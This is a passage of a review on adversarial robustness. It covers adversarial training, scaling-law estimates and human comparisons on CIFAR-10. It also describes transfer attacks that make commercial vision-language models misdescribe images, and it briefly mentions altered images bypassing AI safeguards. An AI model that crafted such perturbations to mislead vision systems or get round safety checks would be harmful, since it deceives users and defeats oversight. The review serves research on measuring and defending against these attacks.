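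Two pictures chosen for a lecture cannot show how often this happens. The audience had to pick from a list, and Fort reports no control group that saw the unaltered pictures or pictures with equally large random changes. CIFAR pictures are so small and blurry that people sometimes struggle to recognise even the originals. A proper test would show people a random sample of the successful attacks and count how many they misclassify. If they misclassified a large share, robust accuracy at 8/255 would understate how well the classifier agrees with people.

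The demonstration is also hard to reconcile with Fort's earlier belief that small perturbations cannot make people see the wrong object. If 8/255 counts as small, he had found two apparent counterexamples. But that budget is too large to test stability on CIFAR if the perturbations really changed what the pictures show.

Blur, jitter and noise modelled on the eye seemed to stop an attacker with full access to the network, so Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought their finding should make adversarial attacks on human vision seem less likely. They also speculated that people are easier to fool in a brief glimpse because they then get only one or a few "frames", as an ordinary network does. The adaptive attack removed most of the support for their conclusion about attacks on human vision. If anything, it suggests that the same mechanisms in the eye could also be obstacles that an attacker can overcome.

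The defence has had little further development. Fort and Lakshminarayanan presented it at a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, and ML Anthology, a catalogue of machine-learning papers that runs to 2026, lists no later version under Fort's name. The many-resolution idea has stayed in use longer as a way to generate images. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, use it to produce natural-looking images from networks trained only to recognise images. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses the same technique to stop an optimiser from exploiting the quirks of a single model, so that the resulting images also work on other models.

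## Adversarial training and the cost of reaching the human level

Fort and Lakshminarayanan had hoped to match adversarially trained networks without adversarial training. After the adaptive attack cut their method's scores, no other method was again competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The scores of adversarially trained networks have risen for years, but more and more slowly. In 2024 a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimated how much further they could rise and compared the result with an estimated score for people.

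### Where the gains came from

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44% under AutoAttack at 8/255. An early improvement was a 2019 network trained with extra unlabelled pictures, which RobustBench lists at 59.53%. By 2023 the best network scored 71%, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023).

More training data turned out to matter most for robustness. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so later teams used generative models to make millions of new ones. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, measured how much this helps one network design. Trained on real pictures alone, the network scored 77.2% on clean pictures and 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine synthetic pictures for every real one, it scored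 94.4% and 73.8%.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained a larger network on 500 million images, about 300 million of them distinct, and reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. Another of their networks scored 71.7% after training only on generated images, although the models that generated them had learned from real photographs.

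The highest score on the leaderboard comes from a change to the 73.71% network after its training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, started from the idea that small departures from a unit's average response say little about the picture but give an attacker room to work. They measured the average response $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each channel, a group of units that apply the same filter at different positions. Before each activation function, they then added a step that replaces a response $a$ with the average if the two are close:

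$$a \mapsto \begin{cases} \mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma \\ a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This raised robust accuracy by 1.6 points to 75.28% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. Inside the band, the output stays at $\mu$ however the response changes, so the gradient is zero. Amini and colleagues add the step only after training because the zero gradient would interfere with learning. It also interferes with attacks that follow gradients, as Dompteur's emptied cells did, so the measured robust accuracy may be too high. One of AutoAttack's four attacks doesn't use gradients, which reduces this risk, but a better attack could still eliminate the gain.

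| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | 87.3% | 44% |
| Best on the leaderboard, 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.8% | 75.0% |
| Amini and colleagues | 93.6% | 75.3% |

On ImageNet, at 4/255, the same step raised the best leaderboard score from 59.56% to 62.12%. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, found these two results still at the top of RobustBench in mid-2026, when the newest network on the leaderboard dated from 2024. RobustBench was set up to separate real progress from overestimated robustness, so its maintainers invite adaptive attacks on its entries. However, it does not include every strong network.

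The best ImageNet result is considerably higher. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a network that scored 83.9% on clean ImageNet photographs and 71.0% under AutoAttack. The network has a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web. Most of the pictures have no class labels, so the network learns to match each attacked picture to its caption. The training method, AdvXL, saves computation by starting with pictures only 84 pixels wide and weak attacks of one or two steps, then using larger pictures and three-step attacks for a much shorter stage.

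### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more of the same would solve CIFAR-10. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the losses:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{s}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+F)^{t}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training pictures. $F$ is the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far the statistics of the synthetic pictures are from those of real ones (0 is a perfect match). The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third depends on neither, so it is the lowest loss that any amount of training could reach with pictures of a given quality.

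The loss combines the network's error on clean pictures with the disagreement between its answers to the clean and attacked versions. The fitted floor was 0.56 for pictures from one of the better generators, with a distance of 1.76, and 0.48 for perfect pictures. A floor of 0.48 means that robust accuracy levels off near 90%.

The formula also shows how to divide a computing budget between network size and data. With good synthetic pictures, the two should grow at about the same rate, so a network trained with ten times the computation should have roughly three times as many parameters and pictures. By this standard, earlier record-holding networks were too large for their datasets. Bartoldson and colleagues confirmed this by training a network with 79 million parameters that scored 71.59%, about a point more than one with 267 million parameters and the same computing budget.

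Getting close to the plateau would take an impractical amount of computation. The record run took a little over $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, partly because computing a ten-step attack for every picture multiplies the computation needed for training by about nine. With perfect pictures and $10^{25}$ operations, the predicted loss is 0.53, still 0.05 above the floor. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching their human figure would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time. They conclude that better training methods and network designs are needed.

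The $10^{30}$ figure extrapolates the curve to runs four billion times larger than the largest one used in the fit, which took about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations by the researchers' own formula for compute. The estimate also covers only one family of networks, the convolutional WideResNets. Wu and colleagues' network, a vision transformer that uses self-attention, does better on both clean and attacked pictures than the best WideResNet in the study. A change of design can therefore shift the curve, though this one gained only about a point under attack.

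Debenedetti and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a few months earlier with a simpler method. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the size, the loss, the number of attack steps, the length of training and whether they added a million synthetic images. They then fitted a power law to the best network at each level of computation, and found that robust accuracy rises as the number of operations to the power 0.01. Ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01}$, or 1.023, which would raise 71% to 72.7%.

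Starting from 73.71% at $10^{21}$ operations, this power law reaches 90% after roughly nine tenfold increases, which also gives $10^{30}$. This agreement is limited support for the estimate because the exponent has only one significant figure, and an exponent of 0.015 would need only about six tenfold increases. The power law also has no plateau, so it would eventually predict accuracy above 100%. Because the synthetic dataset never exceeded a million pictures, extra computation mostly went into larger networks, more attack steps and longer training rather than new data.

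New data seems to make a large difference. In the AdvXL experiments, a small network trained on ImageNet alone reached 53.0% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. A large one also trained on the web pictures reached 68.2%, using 53 times the computation. This corresponds to an exponent of about 0.06, six times the CIFAR-10 figure, and Wang and colleagues saw no sign of levelling off. Two networks are too few to establish a scaling law, and a curve that starts lower has more room to rise. Still, these results are a reason not to extend the pessimism about CIFAR-10 to photographs in general.

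### Pictures that no longer fit their labels

A plateau below 100% could come from a flaw in the formula, or it could mean that some attacked pictures have no right answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues had shown that a perturbation within the budget can change what a picture depicts. Bartoldson and colleagues checked whether AutoAttack does this on CIFAR-10.

Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, labelled the attacked versions of these pictures and rated their confidence as high or low. The three people then labelled the clean versions.

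On average, the people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked pictures, and GPT-4 to 44%. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four judges gave its original label, or if one person did with high confidence. That left 727 invalid pictures. They called 39% of these deceptive, because the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. One attacked picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to the judges. The other invalid pictures were ambiguous, with no clear object of any class.

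To get a score for the whole test set, the researchers assumed that people would label the other 7,371 attacked pictures perfectly. Adding the roughly 1,675 that the average person got right among the 2,629 gives 90.46%. They noted that this is close to the plateau in their scaling law and concluded that both reflect the same limit, because about a tenth of the attacked pictures no longer match their labels.

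The estimate of a tenth is probably too high. The network's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it got about 630 of the 2,629 pictures wrong before any attack, and some of those may be hard for people as well. People's average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the clean ones, so they missed more than one in ten of the clean pictures. By that measure, about a third of their mistakes would have happened without an attack. The validity rule applies only to the attacked version, so some of the 727 pictures may have been unrecognisable before the attack.

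No one checked the 7,371 pictures that the network got right, either. If people would miss 2% of them, the estimate of human accuracy falls to 89%. Some of these pictures may also have changed class, in which case the network was wrong to keep the old label.

Leaving out the invalid pictures raises both scores:

| Pictures counted | Network | Human estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% | 16.8 points |
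| The 9,273 not counted as invalid | 79.49% | 96.46% | 17.0 points |

Leaving out pictures based on the judges' own mistakes was bound to raise the human score, but it hardly changes the difference between people and the network. Bartoldson and colleagues are right that 73.71% understates the network's performance when compared with a perfect score, since no classifier that agrees with people could get 100%. But invalid pictures don't explain why the network trails the human estimate.

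The study was also small, and its three human judges knew what it was about. The result also says little about larger photographs.

### Why 90.46% is not people's robust accuracy

The network's 73.71% and people's 90.46% are not directly comparable. AutoAttack used the network's gradients to search for perturbations that would fool it. People then saw the resulting images, so for them it was a transfer attack. Bartoldson and colleagues say in a footnote that their human figures show only how often the correct class is still visible, not how people would do under an attack designed to fool them.

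An attack aimed at people would use different perturbations. Without making larger changes, it might fool people on some of the 7,371 pictures where AutoAttack failed to fool the network, and it might fool them more often on the 1,902 valid pictures. The network of Mądry and colleagues did much worse under a white-box attack than under perturbations computed on a separate robust network. Nobody knows whether people would show a similar drop, so 90.46% is best read as an upper limit on human robust accuracy at this budget.

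This weakens the link between the human study and the scaling law. The plateau near 90% is a prediction about future networks under white-box attack, in which the perturbations are computed on the network being tested, whereas the human figure comes from perturbations computed on a network that was 73.71% accurate. Suppose a future network labelled every possible picture exactly as people do. Any perturbation that changed its label would also change the label people gave, and an attack computed on it could find many more pictures whose apparent class can change within the budget. Its robust accuracy might then be well below 90% even though it matched people exactly, and a network that scored higher would be ignoring changes that people see.

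So the researchers had to guess the "human level" in the $10^{30}$ estimate. The true level may be easier to reach, at least on pictures this small and with a budget this large.

### The price in ordinary accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Papers on robustness rarely show how many more, so Bunzel compared 186 networks from RobustBench with ordinary ones. The table gives his figures for the L∞ budgets.

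| Benchmark | Average gap to an ordinary network of the same or a similar design | Clean accuracy of the most robust network | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7.6 points | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 17.5 points | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 91.0% |

The ImageNet gap is the most reliable because Bunzel found an exact match for all 30 designs, whereas he had to use a related design for more than half of the CIFAR networks. The last column exaggerates the loss due to robustness, since the best ordinary networks may also be larger or have more training data.

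More training data has raised both clean and robust accuracy on photographs. Robust accuracy would be expected to rise only as clean accuracy fell if photographs were like the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The transformer of Wu and colleagues gained 17 points on each measure when they added synthetic pictures. Its final version classifies 95.76% of clean pictures correctly, slightly more than the ordinary network that Mądry and colleagues used for comparison in 2017.

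Wu and colleagues also varied the weight that training gives to stability compared with accuracy. Raising it from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, as expected. But robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with a weight of 3 and then fell slightly, to 70.7%, so raising the weight beyond 3 reduced both clean and robust accuracy.

A shortage of data therefore accounts for a good part of the accuracy lost in adversarial training. It may not account for all of it, because ordinary networks also improve with more data. Even AdvXL, trained on a billion images, is seven points behind the best ordinary network on ImageNet.

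Invalid pictures could be another cause. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that the attacks used in training also produce them. If an attack turns a horse into something that looks like a deer, adversarial training teaches the network to call it a horse, which can only make it worse at recognising deer. Nobody has yet measured how much accuracy this loses. If the loss is large, varying the budget from picture to picture could recover some of it.

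### General stability, or stability to one kind of change?

Adversarial training may give a network something like a built-in rejection of small changes in general, or it may make the network stable only to the kind of change it was trained on. The second possibility is closer to Fort's view that the method corrects mistakes one at a time.

The evidence suggests that adversarially trained networks reject the kind of change they were trained on, at least for some pictures. Apart from additions such as the MeanSparse step, these networks have no hidden gradients or random choices for an adaptive attack to get around, and their scores have mostly held up. They also resist new perturbations of test pictures they had never seen, which would be unlikely if they had learned their corrections one by one. But even the best CIFAR-10 network fails on a quarter of the pictures.

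Kinds of perturbation that a network was not trained on are a harder test. Wang and colleagues trained AdvXL only on L∞ perturbations, then attacked it with an L2 budget of 2 and an L1 budget of 75. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the individual changes, so an L1 budget of 75 allows an attacker to turn 25 pixels from black to white. The table compares AdvXL with an earlier robust network, also trained only on L∞ perturbations and tested at two picture sizes.

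| Network | Clean | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 2 | L1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier network, 224 × 224 pictures | 77.0% | 57.7% | 47.0% | 22.2% |
| Earlier network, 336 × 336 pictures | 78.2% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| AdvXL | 83.9% | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

The first two rows show that larger pictures alone bring a big gain against L2 and L1 attacks, because these attacks have a limit on total change, and the same total has less effect when spread over more pixels. AdvXL finished its training on 336 × 336 pictures, so the second row is the fairer comparison. AdvXL's accuracy is higher than that row's by 12 points under the L∞ attack, 14 under L2 and 13 under L1. The improvement carried over fully to L2 and L1 attacks, which the training never included, and this is the best evidence that adversarial training at scale teaches something general.

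The L2 result is less surprising than the L1 result. Spread evenly over a 336 × 336 picture, an L2 budget of 2 changes each value by less than one brightness step. AdvXL was trained on changes of up to four steps, so its training covered many L2 perturbations. An L1 budget of 75 would be far too faint to matter if spread evenly, so the attacker has to make large changes to a few pixels, which the training never covered. AdvXL's accuracy drops 37 points from its clean level under the L1 attack, compared with 13 under the L∞ attack. A person would probably notice 25 white specks among more than 100,000 pixels and still name the object.

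Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, found evidence of the same weakness when testing ten L∞-trained networks from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard under several norms. Robust accuracy averaged 23.5 points lower under the most damaging norm than under L∞, and L1 attacks consistently did the most harm. Talluri also cites a 2023 benchmark of 16 networks and nine types of attack, in which accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. The size of such drops depends heavily on the budget chosen for each norm, since a large enough budget defeats any network. These results show that an L∞ score is a poor guide to robustness against other attacks, but they don't compare networks with people.

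Scores for unfamiliar changes may also be less reliable, because researchers have spent less effort on attacks that use them. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) introduces an attack that alters a few pixels, up to 20 per CIFAR-10 picture when the network is robust. On a set of CIFAR-10 networks, most of them robust, it succeeded in 455 cases where an existing attack failed, and failed in 263 where the existing attack succeeded. Testing with either attack alone would therefore have overstated the networks' robustness.

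The same problem was starker in speech recognition. When Liao and colleagues altered the speech itself instead of adding noise, adversarially trained versions of Whisper got most words wrong. Adversarial training makes networks stable against changes somewhat beyond those it covers, and further beyond them in larger networks with more data, but this stability weakens as the changes become less familiar, so the results fit neither view exactly.

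People seem to tolerate specks, noise and rebuilt speech without practising on each one, although nobody has directly attacked people with any of these. If that tolerance comes from a better understanding of what makes something a horse or a deer, a network would need the same understanding to match it. Robust accuracy alone does not seem to provide this, as Reznik and colleagues found that robust ImageNet classifiers still place category boundaries differently from people.

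## Small perturbations and today's large vision-language models

A network might learn to tolerate unfamiliar changes, as people seem to, just by training on as wide a range of pictures as people see. Large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary text, are a good test of this idea because some contain parts trained on billions of pictures, and the open ones have usually not been trained to resist small perturbations.

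### How an error in the encoder reaches the text

*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes the design that most current models share. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, a small connecting network converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the user's question. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that many researchers study, uses the image encoder from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The encoder divides a 336 × 336-pixel picture into 576 squares and produces a vector for each.

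The language model never receives the pixels. If a perturbation moves the encoder's output from vectors typical of a dog to vectors typical of a cat, the language model has no other information about the image and will probably describe a cat. For example, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, showed LLaVA an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, and LLaVA described an abstract picture of a person swimming. They then gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet only this description and asked it to pick a category. Claude picked "seashore", whether it reasoned briefly or at length.

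An attacker can therefore target the encoder alone, although this works better on some models than others. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports success rates above 45% at larger budgets for one small open model, Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, but only about 2% at every budget for another, Phi-3.5-Vision.

### More data, larger models and visible changes

In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues tested 36 image models, each trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. The models included ordinary classifiers, many versions of CLIP, and networks such as DINOv2 that learn from pictures without labels or captions.

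The researchers used six kinds of change: random shifts in colour, contrast or brightness; two families of semi-transparent geometric patterns laid over the picture; manipulations with objects from another image collection; common corruptions such as blur; and artistic renditions of the same objects. They counted a change as successful if a model classified the original correctly but not the altered version.

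On average, the success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training pictures and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in model size. But larger models are usually trained on more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues estimated the two effects together, the success rate fell by 12.5 points for every tenfold increase in model size and by only 0.46 points for every tenfold increase in data. By that estimate, going from the smallest dataset to the largest, which has about 18,000 times as many pictures, lowers the success rate by only two points.

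The choice of pictures seemed to matter more than their number. The largest DINOv2 model had the lowest success rate, 10.3%, after training on 142 million carefully selected pictures. Two SigLIP models of roughly similar size came close, but they were trained on about 155 times as many pictures. Most CLIP models, which learn from captioned pictures collected from the web, did worse than the size of their datasets would predict. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of selection, because the models also differ in design and training method.

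These results don't show how the models respond to an attack, because the changes were mostly visible, had no size limit, and were not computed from any model's gradients. Whisper's varied training data helped it with random noise but hardly at all with computed perturbations, and the same could be true of vision-language models and images.

### Attacks on the leading commercial models

Companies keep the weights of their leading models secret, so outside researchers have to use transfer attacks. They compute the perturbation on open networks, using a second picture as the target, and then ask the commercial model to describe the altered picture. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 all described an altered picture of a panda as a dog.

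*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reported the first very high success rates. Jia and colleagues tested newer models in August 2026, and *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the GPT-6 family. The table gives results at a budget of 16/255, four times the usual budget for ImageNet.

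| Model | Attack success | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 | 78% | Li and colleagues |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61% | Jia and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76% | Jia and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81% | Jia and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | Zhao and colleagues |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | Zhao and colleagues |
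| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | Zhao and colleagues |

Attacks succeed much less often when the perturbation budget is smaller. At 8/255, the 2025 attack succeeded on 82% of pictures with GPT-4o, 46% with Gemini 2.0 and 5% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 4/255, the figures were 26%, 11% and 1%. Zhao and colleagues report that every attack they tried at 4/255 was weak against GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

The table does not show whether models are becoming more robust, because the attacks in it differ. But Zhao and colleagues also ran the 2025 attack on the newer models. It succeeded on 40% of pictures with GPT-6 Astra, down from 95% with GPT-4o, and on 85% with Claude Sonnet 5.5, up from 29% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two studies used different models to judge success, but that is unlikely to explain such large changes in opposite directions. If scale and broad training steadily made models more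 robust, both families should have improved.

The GPT-6 models may have more stable encoders than GPT-4o, or their encoders may only be less like the networks used to compute the perturbations, which would make the attack harder. When Zhao and colleagues added two more networks to that set, success at 16/255 rose from 60% to 73% with GPT-6 Astra and from 61% to 75% with GPT-6.1 Sol. The lower figures were therefore partly due to the limits of the attack. The weak results at 4/255 could have the same cause, but only someone with access to the weights could find out.

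Filtering a picture before giving it to the model helps somewhat. Jia and colleagues tried six filters on six commercial models from earlier in 2026. Without a filter, the attack succeeded on 85.5% of pictures on average. JPEG compression reduced this to 80.3%, and the best filter, a trained network, reduced it to 58.7%. An attacker who knew about the filter could take it into account, as attackers did with early defences for image classifiers.

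Altered images can also weaken a model's safeguards against harmful answers, as Zimmerman (2026) reports in *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*.

### What counts as a success

These success rates depend on a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how similar the description of the attacked picture is to a description of the target picture. Li and colleagues counted a score of 0.3 or more as a success, while Jia and colleagues required 0.5.

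The attacks succeed much less often under stricter scoring. With a threshold of 0.8, the best attack in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) succeeded on 17.7% of pictures against GPT-5.4, 25.0% against Claude 4.6 and 25.5% against Gemini 3.1. Li and colleagues listed several keywords for each target picture, and GPT-4o's descriptions matched at least a quarter of them for 82% of the pictures, but all of them for only 13%. The attacks usually convey the target's general subject but lose much of the detail.

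The lenient score is more relevant to a comparison with people, since someone who calls a panda a dog has made a mistake whichever breed they name. But it measures resemblance to the target, not whether the model still recognises the original, so a description that mentioned both a panda and a dog might count as a successful attack. A failed attack does not mean that the model was right, either. Li and colleagues found that after some older attacks failed, many of the descriptions were vague, such as that the picture was blurry or abstract. These rates therefore can't be converted directly into a classifier's robust accuracy.

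### Encoders with adversarial training

Since the error starts in the encoder, replacing the encoder is an obvious remedy. *Robust CLIP* (2024) describes a method called FARE, which adapts CLIP's encoder without needing labels. Let $\phi_0$ be the original encoder and $\phi$ the new one. For each training picture $x$, the method tries to make the following quantity small:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_0(x)\right\|_2^2$$

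The attack searches for the permitted change to a picture that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output for the clean picture. Training then reduces that distance. Because the new encoder's output for clean pictures also stays close to the original's, it can replace the original encoder in LLaVA without retraining the language model. An earlier method that trained on class labels also made LLaVA resist attacks, but its descriptions of clean pictures got worse.

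Later teams have improved on this. *Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) reports that its version of CLIP consistently beat earlier robust versions. Another model, Delta2-LLaVA, used adversarial training from the start, first when training the encoder on captioned web images and then when training the whole model to follow instructions. Both stages used a budget of 8/255.

McDonald and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA on a standard set of questions about pictures, under the same white-box attack. The ordinary version answered none correctly, one with a FARE encoder trained at 2/255 answered 23% correctly, and Delta2-LLaVA answered 61% correctly.

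They also used Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs that other researchers altered in 2023, by up to 16/255, to fool Google's Bard. The models had to choose the right label from 30. The table shows their accuracy when they answered immediately and when they first described the picture and reasoned about it.

| Version of LLaVA | Clean, immediate | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, immediate | Attacked, reasoning |
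|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The robust encoders lowered scores by about eight points on clean photographs and raised them by 18 to 24 points on attacked ones. Delta2-LLaVA did as well on the attacked photographs as on the clean ones, but these were transfer attacks, and it was still quite vulnerable to white-box attacks.

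*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that robust CLIP also did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of the paper's tests of natural variation. People handle both small perturbations and natural variation well, so a robust encoder may move closer to human vision on small perturbations but further from it on natural variation.

### Longer reasoning

Longer viewing sometimes helps people with altered pictures, and OpenAI has tested something loosely similar with reasoning models. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let the models spend more computation before answering, without any adversarial training. The success rate of many text-based attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

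The researchers gave the Attack-Bard photographs to a version of o1 that accepts images. Pictures were harder, and more reasoning lowered the attack's success only from 46% to 39%, according to McDonald and colleagues. Accuracy on the clean photographs also rose, so some of the seven-point drop probably reflects better classification in general. Zaremba and colleagues left stronger attacks on images to future research.

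Tests of other commercial models found even less benefit from reasoning. Li and colleagues' attack succeeded on 94% of pictures with o1 and 95% with GPT-4o, and on 35% with the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 and 37% with the ordinary version. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used a very strict threshold of 0.9 and reports that the same attack succeeded on 3.0% of pictures with Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.6% with its "thinking" version. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.3% and 0.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that the two versions of a model share their image-processing parts and that the reasoning happens only in text.

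The attack by Zhao and colleagues succeeded on 98% of pictures with o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model. O3 sometimes flagged suspicious marks in a picture but still gave the answer the attacker wanted. People, by contrast, tend to notice that something looks odd and still name the right object.

McDonald and colleagues argue that reasoning helps only if the encoder preserves enough of the picture to reason about. They adapted the encoder of another open model, InternVL 3.5, with FARE. Longer reasoning then brought significant gains on Attack-Bard, which it had not done with the original encoder. On one picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the adapted model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning and answered correctly, while the original model mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent, and answered incorrectly.

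The explanation is plausible, but the table above supports it only weakly. Reasoning improved accuracy on attacked photographs by 6.5 points for ordinary LLaVA and 9.5 points for the FARE version. The researchers call the second gain significant and the first not, but the two gains differ by only six photographs out of 200. Results from two much larger models without robust encoders support the explanation better. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B gained 0.5 points on attacked photographs and 5 on clean ones, while Qwen-2.5-VL-72B gained 5 on attacked photographs and 10.5 on clean ones.

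Another experiment used a white-box attack to try to make the models call a football a cube. The prompt described the ball as round and instructed the models to trust the text if the picture disagreed. With a budget of 64/255, and averaged over 12 similar tasks, the attack on Delta2-LLaVA needed 25 steps without the instruction and 63 when the prompt repeated the description five times. This is weak evidence of better vision, because the text supplied the answer and the extra steps show only that a successful attack took longer to find.

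Reasoning takes time and computation, and more of it can make a model less robust. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found this consistently in language models when the intermediate steps were exposed.

### People and models on the same pictures

Zimmerli and colleagues showed six people and five image models photographs from ten classes, overlaid with a geometric pattern at three strengths. People had no time limit and saw 25 photographs at each strength. They scored above 93% at every strength, while even the best models got about 13% wrong when the pattern was half opaque. An ordinary ResNet50 did badly even with the faintest pattern. People were more robust in this test, although the sample was small and the pattern was plainly visible.

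The closest direct comparison for small perturbations is still the one on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures, in which GPT-4 gave the original label less often than people did. The newer attacks allow only an indirect comparison. At 16/255, the people tested by Veerabadran and colleagues made relatively few errors when naming one altered picture at a time, while most of the commercial models in the table usually described the attacker's target. However, the perturbations came from different source networks, and the networks used to attack the commercial models probably have much more in common with those models than with people.

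In a small study, Zhao and colleagues showed people some of their attacked pictures to check how noticeable the perturbations were, not to find out what people thought the pictures showed. The results therefore can't establish whether the perturbations fooled people, since someone can notice faint marks on a panda and still recognise it, or might misread a picture without noticing any marks.

*Search-Based Testing of Modality Sensitivity in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a better format for such a test. Online workers saw altered pictures with the same prompts that four vision-language models received, and drew boxes around the objects they were asked to find. They could also reject a task because the picture was unclear, so people who saw nothing that fit were not forced to choose. Showing people the pictures that fooled GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5.5, and asking them to describe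 the pictures in their own words, would directly test whether the alterations change what people see.

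## Whether robust networks sort images as people do

An attack on a photograph tests a network only on images close to that photograph. Most possible images look nothing like a photograph, and networks confidently label many of those too, as AlexNet did when it classified the fooling images as bagels and pinwheels. A robust network that sorted images as people do would match their judgments on strange pictures as well as on slightly altered ones. Researchers have tested for this by measuring how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class, and by asking people to judge pictures designed so that two networks label them differently.

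### How much a network counts as a cat

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images that it confidently assigns to that class:

$$\mathrm{PM}_c = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > 0.9\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of values in an image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10, and $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$. To sample the set for cats, the researchers started from an image of random noise and followed the network's gradient until the network was more than 90% confident that the image showed a cat. They collected up to a million samples per class and estimated how many dimensions the samples filled.

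Their main estimate is the participation ratio. Let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_D$ be the variances of the samples along $D$ perpendicular directions, chosen so that the samples vary independently along each. The ratio is then

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

Equal variance in three directions and none in the rest gives a ratio of 3. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give a ratio of only 1.4, because most of the variance is in one direction. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. For large sets, this estimate is only a lower bound, because even a million samples are too far apart.

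| Images of one CIFAR-10 class | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| What an ordinary network accepts | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| What the most robust networks accept | about 250 | about 150 |

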